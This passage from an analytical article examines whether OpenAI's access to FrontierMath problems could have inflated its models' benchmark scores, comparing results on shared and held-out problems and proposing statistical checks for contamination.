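OpenAI could have raised its scores by training models on the problems, which is called contamination, or by using the problems to choose between model designs, which is called hill-climbing. Some of the improvement from hill-climbing would be real, because a method that helps with a few hundred hard problems often helps with others. If OpenAI ran the benchmark once on a finished model and changed nothing afterwards, access would not have raised the score.

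The verbal agreement that Besiroglu described in January 2025 covered only training. He did not mention any limit on how often OpenAI could test models on the problems or what it could do with the results. In a longer post a few days later, Epoch AI explained who owned the problems and who could see them, but did not mention the training agreement.

Some readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders might be unable to check it and developers often train on data without noticing. Another reader thought a written promise would still help, because OpenAI would face a greater legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

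OpenAI's denial went further than the agreement. In a statement recorded by bruce, OpenAI employee Nat McAleese said the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all", and had not trained on any data derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it. McAleese also said that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it fixed o3's training data, and looked at o3's results on them only after choosing which version to announce. If this account is right, access did not raise the December score.

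The dates fit this account. Epoch AI says OpenAI used a 180-problem version dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the broadcast. OpenAI may have received some problems earlier, but work on the benchmark had begun only around September, so the company had little time to build them into o3. When Glazer vouched for the score, he meant that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset.

The denial and the dates are weak evidence about later models. OpenAI released a different version of o3 four months after the announcement and has released many models since, and it had the problems throughout. The contractor who first publicised the funding accepted that McAleese's statement, if true, disproved a rumour that OpenAI had used FrontierMath to guide o3, but still expected OpenAI to use it for future models. McAleese had called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable", and the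 contractor thought most of the value, apart from marketing, would come from guiding development.

It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI hill-climbed on FrontierMath, meaning that it used scores on the benchmark to choose between model designs. The usual argument that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems is that doing so would ruin a valuable test. This argument also makes hill-climbing more likely, because a test is valuable to a developer largely for making such choices.

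### Testing on demand

OpenAI could use the problems to score small experimental models and unfinished versions of large ones, and so learn which ideas to pursue. One critic suggested that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to check a process reward model, which grades each step of another model's solution and can steer that model towards promising lines of reasoning. This could improve OpenAI's models without training any of them on FrontierMath problems.

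OpenAI has run the benchmark repeatedly on at least one later product, ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web. Epoch AI graded 16 of OpenAI's runs and included them in its October 2025 count of the problems that any model had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch thought web search was the likely reason, but did not report how many of the 14 were held out. The runs show that OpenAI could test a model many times, but they are not evidence of hill-climbing.

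Most other developers, according to Epoch AI, have only the 12 public samples.

One defender of the arrangement replied that OpenAI could have built a test from its own training problems, though a critic doubted it would work as well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could also each have hired mathematicians directly, so FrontierMath probably did not give OpenAI a research tool that its rivals couldn't get.

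The reply is weaker as a defence of the scores. A developer that commissions its own problems can use them to improve its models at mathematics, but OpenAI could do so with the same problems the public uses to compare its models with other developers' models.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids this unequal access by making its problems public. None of its 68 problems had a known solution as of August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can account for contamination by comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

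### The held-out set

Problems that OpenAI could not see would provide a check on its scores, but Epoch's descriptions of this held-out set were inconsistent. According to the contractor, Besiroglu wrote on X on 20 December 2024 that the set had independent funding. On 19 January he wrote as if it already existed, calling it an unseen set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", which Fortune (2025) quoted two days later. But Glazer said, also on 19 January, that the set did not exist yet and that Epoch was developing it to test OpenAI's model on problems the company had never seen.

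A few days later, Epoch wrote that it was still finalizing the set, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. This was a weaker safeguard than the one Glazer had described. A company with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or have a model attempt each problem many times and train it on the most common answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either.

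By early 2026, Epoch was withholding from OpenAI the answers to 53 problems in Tiers 1–3, and both the statements and the answers for 20 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's systems still receive the Tier 4 statements when Epoch tests an OpenAI model. To guard against similar leaks to other developers, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers and tested Google's Deep Think with data storage turned off. A developer that kept the questions would still not have Epoch's answers.

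Epoch does not seem to have published a separate score for o3 on the held-out set. In March 2025, a contributor to the benchmark noted that no results for the set appeared to be public. They added that a dataset with "Private" in its name was easy to mistake for the held-out set. Epoch used that dataset for its April test of the released o3, and it also includes the many problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

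The closest thing to an answer is a footnote to Epoch's October 2025 report on Deep Think, where Epoch wrote that it had not observed statistically significant differences between OpenAI models' results on the held-out problems and on the others. The footnote does not give the scores or list the models.

A held-out score for the released o3 would not have told us much. At 10%, the model would have solved about five of the 53 problems, and luck could easily have changed that by two or three. Testing the December version would have been more useful. It should have solved about 13 if it could really solve 25% of such problems, but only about five if access had raised its score from 10%. A test would usually have distinguished between these possibilities, but OpenAI never released that version.

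### Later models on the two sets

Epoch AI has published separate results for a few later OpenAI models. *FrontierMath Tier 4* (October 2025) covers GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro, and a later post gives results for GPT-5.4 Pro on all four tiers. In the table, "shared" problems are those whose statements and solutions OpenAI has.

| Model | Tier | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved |
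|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) |

Only the Tiers 1–3 result points towards an advantage from access, with a gap of 10 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of these problems overall, so the standard error of the gap is:

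√(0.50 × 0.50 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 7.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from OpenAI's model doing roughly 5 points worse on the shared problems to 25 points better. Epoch correctly reported that the gap was not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real advantage.

An advantage of 10 points on the shared problems would have been enough to put GPT-5.4 Pro ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In a table that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50.0% on Tiers 1–3, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.9%. If access had given GPT-5.4 Pro that advantage, it would have scored about 42% without access.

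In Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro scored lower on the problems shared with OpenAI than on the others. Epoch described this as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair, because a model that had memorised answers should do better on the shared problems. But having the answers is unlikely to make a model worse at those problems, so the lower score needs another explanation.

Luck could explain the gaps. If the two sets were equally hard for GPT-5.2 Pro, the probability of a gap at least as unlikely as the one observed would be about 3%, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the figure is about 7%. The three Tier 4 results aren't independent of one another, because related models attempted the same 48 problems.

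The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier than the shared ones, and GPT-5.4 Pro's results support this. It scored 10 points higher on the shared problems than on the held-out ones in Tiers 1–3, but 30 points lower in Tier 4, a difference of 40 points with a standard error of about 16. Access is unlikely to help in one part of the benchmark and hurt in another, so the shared and held-out problems probably differ in difficulty in Tiers 1–3, Tier 4, or both.

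Such a difference in difficulty could hide an advantage. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 15% of the shared Tier 4 problems without OpenAI's access, and that access raised this to 25%. If the held-out problems were easy enough for it to solve 55% of them, the results would match the table. In Tiers 1–3, the held-out problems may instead be harder, in which case the 10-point gap would not be evidence of an advantage.

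Rivals' scores on the same two sets would help to separate difficulty from access. Google and Anthropic have neither set, so any gap in their models' scores should come from difficulty or chance. We could then estimate OpenAI's advantage as:

(OpenAI's shared score − its held-out score) − (the rival's shared score − its held-out score)

If a Google model also did 30 points worse on the shared Tier 4 problems than on the held-out ones, OpenAI's estimated advantage would be zero. If it did 40 points worse, the estimate would be 10 points. Epoch grades every problem when it tests a model, so it should already have the data, but it does not seem to have published this comparison for any rival. The samples would still be small. The comparison also wouldn't detect hill-climbing that had made OpenAI's models better at FrontierMath questions in general, because that would raise their scores on both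 the shared and held-out problems.

Epoch also doesn't appear to have published separate results for OpenAI's newer models, but we can work out a minimum score for GPT-6 Astra on the held-out problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which means it solved 40 of the 41 non-public problems and missed at most one held-out problem. Epoch had removed seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remained. Astra therefore solved at least 92% of those remaining (12 of 13). It could not have done this by memorising solutions that Epoch had given OpenAI.

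Access has not kept OpenAI ahead of its rivals either. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's model scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. A developer without OpenAI's access could evidently take first place, but that access might still have raised GPT-5.5's score.

### The 2026 correction

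Epoch's 2026 correction of the benchmark offers another way to look for memorised answers. On 11 May, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Seven months earlier, it had known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and had used 10% as a cautious estimate.

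Epoch AI released the corrected benchmark, version 2, on 12 June after a human review. It had corrected or removed 147 problems across the four tiers, but did not state how many were in the held-out set. Epoch AI reported that scores rose but the models' rankings stayed similar.

This gives some evidence about memorisation, although Epoch did not present it as a test. If a problem's official answer was wrong, a model that solved it correctly lost a point under version 1 and gained it under version 2. A model that had memorised the wrong answer gained a point under version 1 and lost it under version 2. If OpenAI's models had memorised many wrong answers, they should have lost ground to their rivals after the correction. The similar rankings suggest that they didn't lose much.

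This is weak evidence. Some of the errors may have been in the problem statements or grading programs, so a memorised answer could still be right after the correction. A model can also lose several points without changing its rank. And the test can't detect hill-climbing, or training that taught a model the methods in the solutions without making it memorise the answers.

An error in one of FrontierMath's public sample problems shows how a more direct test could work. In January 2026, Epoch found that it had misstated the problem. Several models had been giving 281718171540, the right answer to the misstated version, which suggests that they were solving the problem rather than repeating the published answer.

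Epoch could test for contamination by counting how often each model's answer to a non-public problem matched an official answer that later proved wrong. Because FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, a model would rarely give the same wrong answer by chance. It could make the same mistake as the problem's author, but rivals' models should make such mistakes too. If OpenAI's models had matched the wrong answers much more often than rival models of similar ability, and only on the problems shared with OpenAI, that would be strong evidence of contamination.
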